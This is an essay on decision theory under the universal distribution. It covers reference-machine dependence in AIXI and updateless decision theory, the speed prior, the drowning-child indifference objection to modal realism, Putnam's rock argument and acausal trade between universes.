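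Dogmatic weights can make AIXI bad even at prediction. Suppose an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule gets every third bit right. With these weights, AIXI will stick to the rule and do worse than someone who tosses a coin. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this, because a threat about later rewards doesn't affect its choice.

Leike and Hutter also built a machine that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies if it cares about only a fixed number of steps, m. Each program on this machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's m actions. Every way of scrambling them has the same weight, so every action has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter accept that this machine is unnatural, since its design depends on the agent's lifetime and its shortest program has more than m bits.

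These results undermine a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal distribution. With a suitable universal machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. An AIXI that uses a dogmatic machine can get almost the lowest possible score when the measure uses an ordinary one.

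Pareto optimality is a way to compare policies without a measure that weights the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when all computable environments count, because for any two policies there is an environment that rewards the first one's behaviour at the point where they differ and punishes the other's. For someone who believes that every computation exists, this is a strong reason to want a measure.

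An agent can protect itself from a dogmatic prior by exploring. Leike and Hutter cite an algorithm called BayesExp that eventually performs as well as possible on average, whatever machine it uses. To do so, it must sometimes take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. But exploring would not help with p and q, because an agent experimenting in p can learn what happens there but not how much q should count.

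### Averaging over all the machines

If no single machine is special, perhaps an agent should average over many. In the illustration, giving U and V equal shares makes p's weight about 31 times q's, so the agent should act. If U's share falls below about 24 per cent, the agent should refuse. An agent that averages therefore still has to decide what share to give each machine.

Müller tried to find natural weights for universal machines, starting from the idea that a contrived machine is hard to imitate. The machine that prints s on reading a 0 behaves like the ordinary machine as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary machine has to read about a million particular bits before it behaves like the contrived one.

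After a universal machine reads a random bit, it behaves like a machine with that bit built in, so a series of random bits produces a random walk from machine to machine. The walk follows only bits that lead to another universal machine. If it settled into a stable pattern, it would presumably spend much more time at ordinary machines than at contrived ones. The proportion of time it spent at each machine could then serve as that machine's weight, regardless of where the walk began.

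Müller proved that no such pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless series of them, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. A walk that reaches the tenth machine goes on to the eleventh with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, and the chance of leaving halves with each machine. A walk that starts at the first machine therefore has about a 29 per cent chance of following the series forever, which Müller compares to a computer virus.

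Some smaller families of machines have stable weights, but Müller also proved that no such family is unique. If we relabel the outputs of every machine in the family by the same computable rule, such as swapping two particular strings wherever they appear, we get a family that also has stable weights. For some rules, this family differs from the original, and neither is mathematically more natural than the other.

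From this he argued that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. This claim goes beyond what his theorems prove, but there is a simple reason to accept much of it. If relabelling should never matter, any two strings must have the same weight, because some computable rule swaps them. But infinitely many strings can't all have equal weights. So anyone who wants a unique measure has to say why one labelling is better than the rest.

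A comment on the forum post *stationary algorithmic probability* suggests changing the walk so that it jumps back to one chosen machine half the time. That yields something like ordinary program length but requires choosing a machine.

### Mathematics that no machine can run

Even a perfect choice of universal machine would leave out everything that machines can't compute. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, first notes that there are infinitely many universal machines and says he doesn't know what a justification for picking one would look like. He then turns to the limits of computation. He already knew about oracle machines, which are imaginary computers with a device that answers some question no ordinary computer can, such as whether a given program ever stops. But a textbook by Hartley Rogers convinced him that computation is a much smaller part of mathematics than he had realised.

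If the rest of mathematics might exist too, an agent should take it into account, which requires a measure that gives it nonzero weight. Dai tried to define one using set theory, the standard language for describing mathematical objects. His "set theoretic universal measure" gives more weight to structures with shorter descriptions in a formal set theory. The measure covers many structures that no program can produce.

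Dai found that the old problems recurred with set theory. There are many formal set theories, and a structure's shortest description may be longer in one than in another, so choosing a theory is like choosing a machine. He also could not be sure that every possible structure is a set. His counterexample was a device that can decide the truth of any statement of set theory. Extending the language to describe that device would raise the same doubt about the extended language.

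He also worried that an AI with the universal distribution built in might be unable to believe in uncomputable phenomena, whatever it observed. Marchal replied that even Peano arithmetic, a simple set of axioms for the whole numbers, is enough to show that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove that no program solves the halting problem and still, in its decisions, give zero weight to every universe containing a device that solves it. If it met such a device, it would keep looking for a program that explained the answers so far, and one would always exist because any finite list of answers is computable.

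A commenter on *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"* made the related point that the universal distribution is itself uncomputable, which makes it odd to use it on the grounds that everything is computable.

### Charging for computing time

In his 1997 paper, Schmidhuber wrote that the Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time". He later changed his mind, reasoning that if he were a Great Programmer with large but limited resources, he would run all the universes in the fastest possible way, with an algorithm he calls FAST. *The New AI* says that FAST produces the history of our universe as quickly as the fastest program that computes this history, apart from a constant slowdown that may be huge.

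A Programmer with limited resources is also less likely to reach the expensive computations. Schmidhuber therefore proposed that the probability of anything should fall in proportion to the cost of computing it. This is the speed prior. In a simplified version, one takes a program's usual weight and divides it by the number of steps it needs:

weight = 2^(−length) ÷ number of steps

The simplified speed prior divides a program's weight by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as adding a bit does. Suppose that on machine U, the program for universe p is ten bits shorter than the program for q but takes about a million (2²⁰) times as many steps. Then p gets 1,024 times as much weight as q under the universal distribution, but 1,024 times less under the simplified speed prior. With the speed prior, the agent should therefore refuse the act, even though the machine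 is still U.

Using the speed prior, *The New AI* predicts that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", because it would take too many resources. Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one usually means tracking a number for every combination of values its quantum bits can take. With 300 quantum bits there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

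Imagine an investor who must decide whether to pay for a machine with 300 quantum bits. In one universe, quantum theory holds at every scale and the machine works. In another, small experiments give the same results but large machines fail, and this exception adds 50 bits to the program. Under the universal distribution, the first universe is 2⁵⁰ times as heavy, so she should pay if the machine is worth its price. If the working machine makes the first universe 2³⁰⁰ times slower to compute, the simplified speed prior makes the second universe 2²⁵⁰ times as heavy, and she should keep her money. (This assumes that no ordinary program could reproduce the machine's results much faster, which nobody has proved.)

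A large quantum computer that worked well would be strong evidence against the speed prior as a fact about the world, but it could not refute a speed prior that describes only how much the investor cares about each universe. Dai wrote in 2001 that someone who adopts the speed prior as part of her utility function should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible. He also questioned why she should adopt it. Even if a Great Programmer were running FAST, he saw no reason to care about each universe according to how little computation it took to run.

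*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) uses the speed prior for the more practical reason that a computer can finish calculating a version with fixed limits on length and time, although that version is not guaranteed to be close to the full speed prior. The choice is unusual for a work on quantum algorithms, given what Schmidhuber expected of large quantum computers. The speed prior also does not remove the original problem, because a program's length and number of steps both depend on the machine.

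### Three ways to settle on a machine

Choosing the simplest universal machine would require a measure of simplicity. If a machine is simple when another machine can imitate it with a short interpreter, then every universal machine is simplest relative to itself, because it needs no interpreter to imitate itself. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some reference machine, but object that this "just pushes the choice" to the reference machine.

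Their own results show that the requirement would not even exclude dogmatic machines. With an ε of 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. An interpreter that lets an ordinary machine run the dogmatic machine's programs needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the rule and ε. That description can be short if the rule is as simple as "do nothing".

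Still, people who use only machines with short interpreters for one another will agree about many decisions. Suppose the interpreters between U and V are 1,000 bits each. If p's program is 10,000 bits shorter than q's on U, it is at least 8,000 bits shorter on V, so the same choice is better on both machines unless the stakes are astronomically unequal. People using U and V can disagree only in closer cases, but these include many of the cases that motivated UDT. In counterfactual mugging, a difference of one bit can determine whether to pay or refuse, so a small change of machine can reverse the answer.

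Others would use physics to choose the machine. Perhaps the right one has basic operations that are simple in nature, or gives the laws we observe a short program. Müller shows why physics may not settle even how to describe a box of gas as a string. One person might record the particles' positions before their velocities, while another does the reverse or uses a different data format. The same state of the gas becomes a different string in each case, and the strings can differ in complexity.

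An agent who hasn't ruled out other universes faces a further difficulty. People in p could choose a machine on which the laws of p are short, and people in q could do the same for q, so each group would end up with a measure that favours its own universe. An updating agent might accept this as another way of learning from experience. But using the observed laws of physics to set the weights amounts to updating on them, which an updateless agent is not supposed to do.

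The remaining option is to treat the choice of machine as a matter of values. Measure is then a caring measure, as Dai concluded after the case of the copied prisoner. The agents who use U and V care about different things, so neither has to show that the other's machine is defective.

The drawback is that one can no longer say what is wrong with the contrived machines. Someone who uses the machine that gives half the weight to s cares enormously about one string of coin tosses, and a dogmatic agent cares mostly about universes that punish disobedience. These values are strange but not mistaken. When Dai asked why he should care in proportion to the speed prior, Finney answered that he lived in the universe and its reality affected him, so he couldn't "just choose whatever reality" he liked. That is a reason to care about one's own universe, but it doesn't determine how much to care about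 any other.

People are also unlikely to have values this precise. Hardly anyone prefers one universal machine to another, and someone asked to choose between U and V would probably want to know which choice was correct. If her values don't favor either machine, calling the measure a value doesn't settle which act she should choose in the illustration.

### Agents inside the programs they reason about

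*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes a different defect of AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment but isn't itself computable, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain another AIXI. It also treats its own behaviour as something outside the world. The paper describes an agent that assigns weights to whole universes, each of which is a program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. This agent has to predict what it will do as well as what it will see.

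To do this, it must predict other agents who are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues handle this circularity with an imaginary device they call a reflective universal inductor. The device answers whether the next bit is a 1 with a probability above a given number. Its answers come from a weighted mixture of all programs, including programs that consult the device. They prove that a consistent set of answers exists. An agent with access to the device can give some weight to the universe it is in, even if that universe contains other agents of the same kind.

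This doesn't remove the dependence on a machine. The device uses one particular set of starting weights, so every agent who consults it has the same ones. These agents would all use the same machine, but only because the designer of the device had already chosen between U and V. Meulemans and colleagues list the shared weights as a drawback. An older device, the reflective oracle, answers questions about what a single program will output. It lets agents have different starting weights, so the disagreement between U and V returns.

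The weights can affect whether these agents cooperate. A universe in which two agents are alike usually has a shorter program, because one piece of code can describe both. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the universal distribution an agent's behaviour is therefore always some evidence about the rest of its universe, which may include other agents. The strength of this evidence still depends on the machine.

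Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent who treats its own choice as evidence should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other player's choice will match its own is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. One universal machine might imply a probability of 80 per cent and another 60 per cent, in which case the agent should cooperate under the first and defect under the second.

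Unlike an updateless agent, these agents update, so their predictions improve with experience. But they may still have mistaken beliefs about actions they never try. Meulemans and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter on dogmatic beliefs and leave adapting better exploration methods to future work. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) praises the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, partly because a randomized algorithm can approximate it more and more closely. The paper's main reservation is that the agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

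Müller has taken a different approach since his work on averaging. In *Algorithmic idealism* (2024, revised 2025), he asks what a person should expect to experience next, without first asking what the world is like. His example is a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and run him as a simulation. The patient knows exactly what the company will do, but still wants to know whether he will wake up in the simulation. Müller thinks no list of facts about the world can answer this question, and proposes to answer it with the mathematics of program length.

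His earlier paper *Law without law* deals with machine dependence by postulating that the theory's only predictions are those that come out the same for every permitted choice of weights. This avoids the problem, because a claim on which U and V disagree is not a prediction of the theory. The remaining predictions are mostly about the long run, where the constant factor matters less and less. For a single choice, the postulate can leave the agent with no answer. The act that gains 1 in p and loses 10 in q is good under one machine and bad under the other, so requiring agreement doesn't determine whether to perform it.

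## The drowning child: does choice matter if everything happens?

Choosing a measure is worthwhile only if people's acts make some difference to the universes it weighs, and one argument concludes that they make none. Suppose a woman who believes that every computation is realized somewhere passes a pond where a child is drowning. She could easily wade in, and would only get her clothes wet. But she thinks that whatever she does, a child just like this one is saved in one universe and another drowns in a different one, so it isn't obvious what wading in would achieve.

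### The argument from indifference

Philosophers first raised this problem for Lewis's modal realism, which Bricker (2014) sums up as the claim that talk of possible worlds is the literal truth. On Lewis's account, saying that a person could have done something means that a counterpart of hers, someone very like her in another world, does it. So if the woman saves the child but could have walked on, a counterpart of hers walks on.

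In 1974 Robert Adams asked what is wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway. Mark Heller built a full argument on this question in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). Cresswell's *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can* (2005) quotes Heller's two main cases. In one, a child called Righty is drowning, and Roz, the only person who can help, could easily row out to her. Heller says Roz obviously must do so, and any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

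The other case adds Lisa, who faces the same choice about a child called Lefty on a distant planet. Roz and Lisa have identical brain states, and each will rescue the child only if a particular electron has spin up. The laws of physics guarantee that their two electrons have opposite spins, so if Roz saves Righty, Lefty drowns, and if Roz walks on, Lisa saves Lefty. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear duty to save Righty. He argues that modal realism always puts everybody in this position, because a counterpart always does what we don't. Since we plainly ought to save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

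Pruss (2021) extended the argument to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If total reality is the same whatever we do, preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit. He thinks this destroys the half of ethics that concerns consequences and leaves at most duties about a person's own conduct.

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, accepted that nobody can change the total of good and evil across all worlds, but denied that people care about that total. Someone who wants to live wants to live herself, not just for a person of her kind to live in some world or other. Similarly, the woman at the pond can want not to be a person who lets a child drown. Lewis wrote that such a decision will not matter to reality as a whole, "but it still matters to you".

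In a forum post, *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, sordavie (2004) objects that this reply conflicts with Lewis's own theory of causation. On that theory, roughly, the woman causes a death if the child survives in the nearest worlds where she acts differently. So anyone who cares about what she causes would have to care about other worlds. But she can need information about other worlds without caring about them, just as a nurse who worries about a fever has to read the thermometer without worrying about the thermometer itself.

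A more serious weakness is that the reply seems to make the woman's own record the point of the rescue. Cresswell finds this a strange thing to say about morality and compares it to the view that we are responsible only for our own poor, a substantive moral position that some people reject. Pruss adds that the idea of one's own conduct may not make sense in a branching universe, because if the woman goes into every branch, she is also the person who walks on.

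Lewis conceded that his reply doesn't help utilitarians "of an especially pure sort", who want the greatest total good regardless of where it occurs or who receives it. An agent that adds up consequences over every universe may be very close to such a utilitarian, so it needs another answer.

### Two replies that an updateless agent cannot use

Cresswell replies, without appealing to self-concern, that for a modal realist "my counterpart saves the child" means no more than "I could have saved the child". So the excuse "if I don't save her, my counterpart will" means "if I don't save her, I could have", which is why the woman would be to blame. Cresswell thinks she has a duty to save the child if some world open to her in which she does so is better than any in which she doesn't. This test compares individual worlds without adding up their value.

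The reply works for a theory about what "possible" means. It doesn't extend to the all-computations view, which holds that the other universes exist as further parts of reality, like Lisa's planet. Cresswell grants that if the other worlds were merely disconnected parts of actuality, the moral consequences Heller describes would follow.

Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, denies that the woman's act makes no difference. He sets out her choice and her counterpart's like this:

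| | Counterpart saves her child | Counterpart lets her child drown |
|---|---|---|
| The woman saves her child | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| The woman walks on | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

The woman knows that one child will be saved and one will die. But she can't influence her counterpart, and whatever her counterpart does, one more child lives if she wades in. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem reason the same way, since the open box adds a thousand dollars whatever the closed one contains. Lewis accepted that reasoning, and Hill argues that Lewis could have used it here.

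Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem. He says that if the right choice is to take only the closed box, the indifference argument is a serious problem after all. UDT recommends that choice, so an agent that follows UDT can't use Hill's solution.

### The weight of rescued children

Dai (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, quotes a message in which Yudkowsky gave an early version of the updateless reply. If we can define a measure over experiences, Yudkowsky wrote, the frequency of happy ones relative to unhappy ones still depends strongly on our choices. In the terms of UDT, the argument goes as follows:

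1. The list of programs is fixed, and so is the weight of each.
2. Some of these programs run the woman's decision computation with the same input, the sight of a drowning child. It gives the same output every time.
3. Nobody has that output until something works it out, and she works it out by deliberating.
4. The output determines what happens next in all those programs, and therefore the total weight of the universes in which the child is saved.

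We can take all the universes that contain a child drowning in a pond like this one and scale their weights to sum to one.

| Universes | Weight | If she rescues | If she walks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else saves the child | 0.3 | Saved | Saved |
| The woman's computation decides | 0.1 | Saved | Drowns |
| Nobody can save the child | 0.6 | Drowns | Drowns |
| **Weight of rescued children** | | **0.4** | **0.3** |

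The indifference argument is right that some children are saved and some drown in either case. But the child is saved in 0.4 of the measure if her computation returns "rescue" and in 0.3 if it returns "walk on". Suppose a child's life has value v and ruined clothes cost c. Rescuing is then better by

0.1 × (v − c)

The other 0.9 of the measure cancels out, so she should wade in whenever v is greater than c, just as if there were only one universe.

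Heller's case occurs on the all-computations view, because some program runs the woman's computation and then makes her body do the opposite, so that a child is saved only if she decides to walk on. But such a program needs extra instructions. If these take ten bits, the universal distribution gives it 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary version. Deciding to walk on would then save children in about 0.0001 of the measure and let them drown in 0.1. Roz's indifference depends on giving Righty and Lefty equal weight. If Lisa's universe were heavier, as it would be on a contrived reference machine, an updateless Roz should let Righty drown.

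The reply also assumes that the woman values rescues in proportion to their weight. Someone who wanted only that a child like this survive *somewhere* would already be satisfied at 0.3 and would gain nothing from the additional 0.1. Hardly anyone wants only that, and Lewis's remark about wanting to live also applies to wanting a child to live.

Lewis thought it futile to want the whole system of worlds to meet some condition, because it couldn't have been otherwise. On the updateless view, wanting this isn't futile, even though the system couldn't have been otherwise. A chess program's next move follows from its code and the position, but the program still has to compare moves. A version that skipped the comparison because the result was already determined would play badly. If the woman tells herself that the total is fixed and walks on, that reasoning is part of her computation and is the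 reason the total is 0.3.

### An agent that knew every logical truth

The reply depends on the woman not knowing everything. Dai recognized in 2002 that an agent who knew every logical truth about all the universes could not make a decision. If all possible worlds exist, she can't think of her decision in the ordinary way, as helping to settle which one is actual. What each program does follows logically from its code, and her choice is part of what a program does. If she knew every logical truth, she would already know that her computation returns "rescue" before she considered whether it should.

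She would then have nothing to compare it with, because "My computation returns 'walk on'" would be necessarily false, like "7 is even". In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so "if it returns 'walk on', every child is saved" and "if it returns 'walk on', every child drowns" would both be true.

The theory therefore has to let her be uncertain about logic, so that she can treat both outputs as possible, just as most people can treat different values for the millionth digit of pi as possible. It also has to specify which facts would change if her computation returned something else. The children near her instances would drown, but the other passers-by would act as before and 7 would still be odd. UDT leaves these estimates to its mathematical intuition, but doesn't explain how that should work.

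Hill runs into the same difficulty. He needs it to be true that if the woman saved her child, the whole collection of worlds would contain one more saved child. No possible world can make this true, because each possible world is only one member of the collection. He therefore turns to impossible worlds and ranks them by how far they depart from reality, with breaches of logic counting most, then metaphysics, then physical law. The counterpart would change her mind when the woman does only if there were causation between isolated worlds or a necessary connection between two separate people. Lewis's metaphysics rules out both. So in the nearest impossible world the counterpart does what she would have done anyway, and there is one more saved child.

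This ranking doesn't suit UDT. Two instances of the woman in separate universes are also separate people with no causal connection, so Hill's method would change what one does and leave the other's action unchanged. UDT treats their output as a single mathematical fact, so changing it changes what both do, just as every working calculator would show 150 if 12 × 12 were 150. But it is unclear how far such a change should spread. If passers-by who reason almost as the woman does also count, her computation may decide the matter in 0.2 of the measure, and if only exact duplicates count, in much less than 0.1. At the pond, which people count affects only the size of the advantage, but it could change the answer in a case where the act helps in some universes and harms in others.

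### Predicting one's own choice

In his 2006 exchange with Meeker, Dai argued that he could not deduce his own decisions in advance, because an AI could apply any method for doing so to itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. The method could avoid being wrong about such an AI only by giving no answer before the AI had to act.

This shows that no method of self-prediction works for every agent, but a particular agent may still be able to predict itself. The woman, unlike the AI in the argument, wasn't designed to be contrary. She may remember that she has always helped people in danger and correctly conclude that she will do so now. The argument also doesn't rule out someone else predicting her, as Omega predicts people in counterfactual mugging.

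A confident forecast doesn't harm her decision because, unlike a proof, it leaves the other output some probability. One way to guarantee that an agent never finds such a proof is to make it contrary in Dai's sense, which means programming it to do the opposite if it proves what it will choose while it is still deliberating. If its proofs are reliable, it can't find one, because doing the opposite would make the proof's conclusion false.

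### Should belief in many worlds change what anyone does?

In January 2003, members of Dai's mailing list argued about whether beliefs about other branches should affect choices. Dai asked whether it is rational to consider such beliefs, and saw no reason to forbid it. He noted that someone who cares only about her own branch is a special case, with a utility function that ignores the rest.

In *Quantum Decision Theory*, May (2003) saw no reason to consider other branches when making a decision, because nothing done in one branch affects another. He relied on causal decision theory, which tells people to choose acts for what they bring about, not because the acts would be good news. He asked for a convincing example of a decision that should change when other branches are considered.

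The drowning child is not such an example. If the woman's own universe makes up only 0.001 of the measure and she counts only what she causes, her advantage from rescuing is 0.001 × (v − c), which is positive in the same cases as before. May wrote that he does his best in the one universe he can affect and assumes "all the myriad mes are doing the same". If they are, the result across all the universes is the one an updateless agent would choose. Similarly, Marchal told Dai in 2006 that the difference between physical and mathematical existence would not change how anyone prepares coffee.

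May also quoted a joke by the philosopher R.I.G. Hughes. If every outcome of a measurement is certain to happen in some world, it might seem best to bet on the one with the longest odds, except that nobody could transfer the winnings to an account in another world. Weighting the branches also removes the reason to favor the longest odds. A $1 bet at 500 to 1 on a branch of weight 0.001 has a weighted average return of 0.001 × 500 − 0.999 × 1, a loss of about 50 cents.

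A quantum decision theory can give different results even though many-worlds makes the same experimental predictions as its rivals, just as two investors who agree on every forecast can buy different shares if they want different things. May thought that different results would seem to contradict the identical predictions, but the disputed examples all involved different preferences. In one, a woman called Alice sometimes picks the fruit she likes less so that her counterparts will enjoy a variety.

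The following month, Dai described a case in which the two kinds of agent make the same choice for different reasons. A computer prints the millionth binary digit of pi, but in 1 per cent of branches it prints the wrong one. You see a 0, and you will be rewarded if you guess the digit correctly and punished if you don't. A person who cares about her own future starts out 50 per cent confident that the digit is 0, and becomes 99 per cent confident after seeing the printout.

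A person who cares about all her instances keeps her confidence that the digit is 0 at 0.5, even after seeing the printout. If her measure before the printout was m, the instances who see a 0 have measure 0.99m if the digit is 0 and 0.01m if it is 1. Guessing 0 therefore gives her an even chance of rewarding instances with measure 0.99m or punishing instances with measure 0.01m, so she also guesses 0. She learns from observations how much measure her choice affects, but only calculation can change her confidence in a mathematical statement. Dai called this "a very alien way of reasoning" and doubted that people could practise it in daily life.

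He warned that she must not do both. Suppose she can decline to guess, and a wrong guess loses 1,000 times as much as a right one wins.

| Method | Score for guessing 0 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Update the probability | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 | Decline |
| Weigh the instances | 0.5 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ −4.5 | Decline |
| Do both | 0.99 × 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 0.88 | Guess |

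Someone who does both uses the printout twice and takes a very bad bet.

### Rocks that run every program

So far we have assumed that the woman's computation takes place only where something like a brain or a computer carries it out. On the most liberal view of what counts as carrying out a computation, any rock carries it out too. Putnam argued for this in 1988, and *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

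Radiation and gravity keep changing a rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. We can label its conditions during each minute from 12:00 to 12:07 as s1 through s7. If "A" means s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "B" means s2, s4 or s6, then the rock passes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that receives no input. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) takes the idea further: the moments of a conscious life can be scattered through space and time like dust and still make up that life. Readers call this the dust theory.

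Chalmers replies that a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. A computer that adds 2 and 3 would have given a different answer for 2 and 4, but Putnam's reading covers only the states that the rock went through. This condition isn't enough to exclude rocks, because Chalmers proves that any object containing a clock and a dial (a part that stays where it is set) meets it for every automaton without input. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. His own definition requires a state with many components, each matched to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. For any given complicated program, very few objects satisfy this definition.

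Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, on which every open system, over a limited period, goes through the trace of any given automaton's run, meaning the series of states the run actually visits. Philosophers dispute whether a trace is enough for experience. Chalmers mentions Tim Maudlin's doubt, which asks us to imagine blocking a connection in a part of a system that is idle at the time. Blocking the connection changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, but it is hard to believe that this could remove an experience.

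Suppose a trace is enough. One reading of the rock yields a woman who sees a child, wades in and lifts the child out. If we relabel the last few states, the same rock yields a woman who sees a child and walks on. Every reading that contains a rescue has a partner that contains a drowning, so each rock realizes as many drownings as rescues, whether or not the woman at the pond rescues the child. Counting instances therefore can't distinguish between her two options, or any other pair of acts. Counting already fails when all programs run, because the totals are infinite, but here it fails even with a single rock.

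### A measure from outside

If every reading had the same weight, rescues and drownings would always get half the weight each, so only an uneven measure can favour one act. The usual candidate is the universal distribution.

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* explains why this makes rocks unimportant. By Putnam's logic, a list of whole numbers also implements any Turing machine, if we match each number N with the machine's Nth step. But the matching is itself a list of the computation's steps. A program that finds a rescue in a rock must either contain such a list or work out the steps itself. In both cases, we could delete the rock and get the same output from a shorter program. However many rocks there are, they therefore add almost nothing to the weight of any experience.

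By contrast, a program that finds the child in the pond generates a universe from short laws and then locates the child there. What it finds depends on whether the woman wades in, so her two options differ again under this measure, as 0.4 differs from 0.3.

That difference comes from the decision to give shorter descriptions more weight, and from the reference machine that determines which descriptions are short. It doesn't come from facts about what realizes what, because on the liberal view rocks, brains and ponds all realize every computation, including both rescues and drownings. If the reference machine had the list for one rock built in, a rescue or a drowning in that rock could outweigh the child in the pond. Chalmers's stricter definition excludes the rock, but the measure is still needed, because if all programs run, both outcomes have infinitely many proper implementations.

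The updateless reply therefore gives the woman a reason to act only if she already has a suitable measure. If measure is a fact about the universes, walking on is a mistake, because it increases the share of reality in which the child drowns. If measure is only how much she cares, a woman who cares equally about every way of reading a rock as a computation makes no factual or logical mistake by walking on. But she would have to be just as indifferent to her own death. Being run over by a car would not change the balance of readings, so she would have no reason to step out of its way.

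## Trade between civilisations in separate universes

The woman at the pond has instances in many universes, and they all want the child to live. Other universes may contain agents who want different things. Suppose civilisation A, in universe 1, wants widgets, and civilisation B, in universe 2, wants diamonds. They can't exchange goods or messages. In acausal trade, A makes diamonds and B makes widgets anyway, because each has worked out that if it cooperates, the other will too.

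### How two civilisations could trade without contact

One version of the idea relies on prediction:

1. A studies which universes exist and what could live in them. It finds that universe 2 contains B, and that B wants diamonds.
2. A works out how B makes decisions, by simulating B or by proving facts about its decision procedure. B does the same for A.
3. A adopts the policy of making diamonds if B's policy is to make widgets in return. B adopts the matching policy.
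4. Each makes the other's goods at home, and neither ever sees the goods made for it.

A could save resources by making no diamonds, but if B is a good predictor, B would have foreseen this and made no widgets. A's policy therefore matters in universe 2, much as a policy of paying Omega matters in the universe where the coin landed the other way. A also cannot wait for B to deliver and then cheat, because A never observes a delivery.

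The other version relies on similarity. If A and B reason alike, A's decision to help is evidence that B will help too. In UDT's terms, the two decisions are logically tied because the same reasoning produces both. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that humans might manage this kind of cooperation, while trade by mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI. He doubts that there is a sharp line between similarity-based cooperation and mutual simulation, because even similar agents in somewhat different positions have to work out what the other would do while the other is doing the same.

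A commenter on *Universes can specialize* (2026), a forum post about acausal trade, objected that the contents of other universes are fixed, so giving something up here is a pure loss because it can't cause anyone there to do more. The author replied that, as in Newcomb's problem, you choose the output of your decision procedure, which determines both what you do and what good predictors expect you to do. This reply will not persuade someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

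Another commenter could not see how anyone benefits from goods that stay in another universe. The reply was that people benefit only if they care about what happens there. The more weight a widget-lover gives universe 2 in her choices, the more she gains from a widget there, so the terms of any trade depend on the measure.

### Whose weights allow a trade

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. A and B each control all the resources in their own universe. In either universe, one unit of resources makes one widget or one diamond, and value is proportional to quantity. A diverts x units to diamonds, and B diverts y units to widgets.

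Let A's weights for universes 1 and 2 be a1 and a2, and let B's be b1 and b2. A loses x widgets in universe 1 and gains y in universe 2, so its score changes by a2 × y − a1 × x. B's score changes by b1 × x − b2 × y. Therefore:

- A gains if y/x is greater than a1/a2.
- B gains if y/x is less than b1/b2.

Both can gain only if B's ratio is higher than A's.

| Case | A's weights for 1 and 2 | B's weights for 1 and 2 | A needs y/x above | B needs y/x below | Terms that help both |
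|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared measure | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 4 | 4 | None |
| Each gives the other's universe more weight than the other does | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 9 | Anything between 1 and 9 |
| Each favours its own universe | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 | None |

Under a shared measure, whatever A gains, B loses. Both can gain if their ratios are 1 and 9, so that A weights the two universes equally while B gives A's universe a weight of 0.9 and its own 0.1. If A diverts 10 units and B diverts 30, A's score rises by 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10, or 10, and B's rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or 6. When each side favours its own universe, no trade benefits both, because A wants more than nine widgets for every diamond and B won't make even one.

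If measure is a fact about the universes, at least one side of the trade in the middle row is wrong about it, and the trade would end if both learned the truth. If measure instead reflects how much each side cares about each universe, neither is mistaken, and the trade resembles one between people with different tastes.

The last row may be the more natural case. If each civilisation picked a reference machine on which its own laws of physics had a short description, each would favour its own universe, and they would have nothing to trade in this model.

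### Trade under a shared measure

The model assumes both universes are equally good at making both goods. *Universes can specialize* drops this assumption. Its main claim is that different universes are suited to producing different things, so civilisations that share a measure can still gain by specialising.

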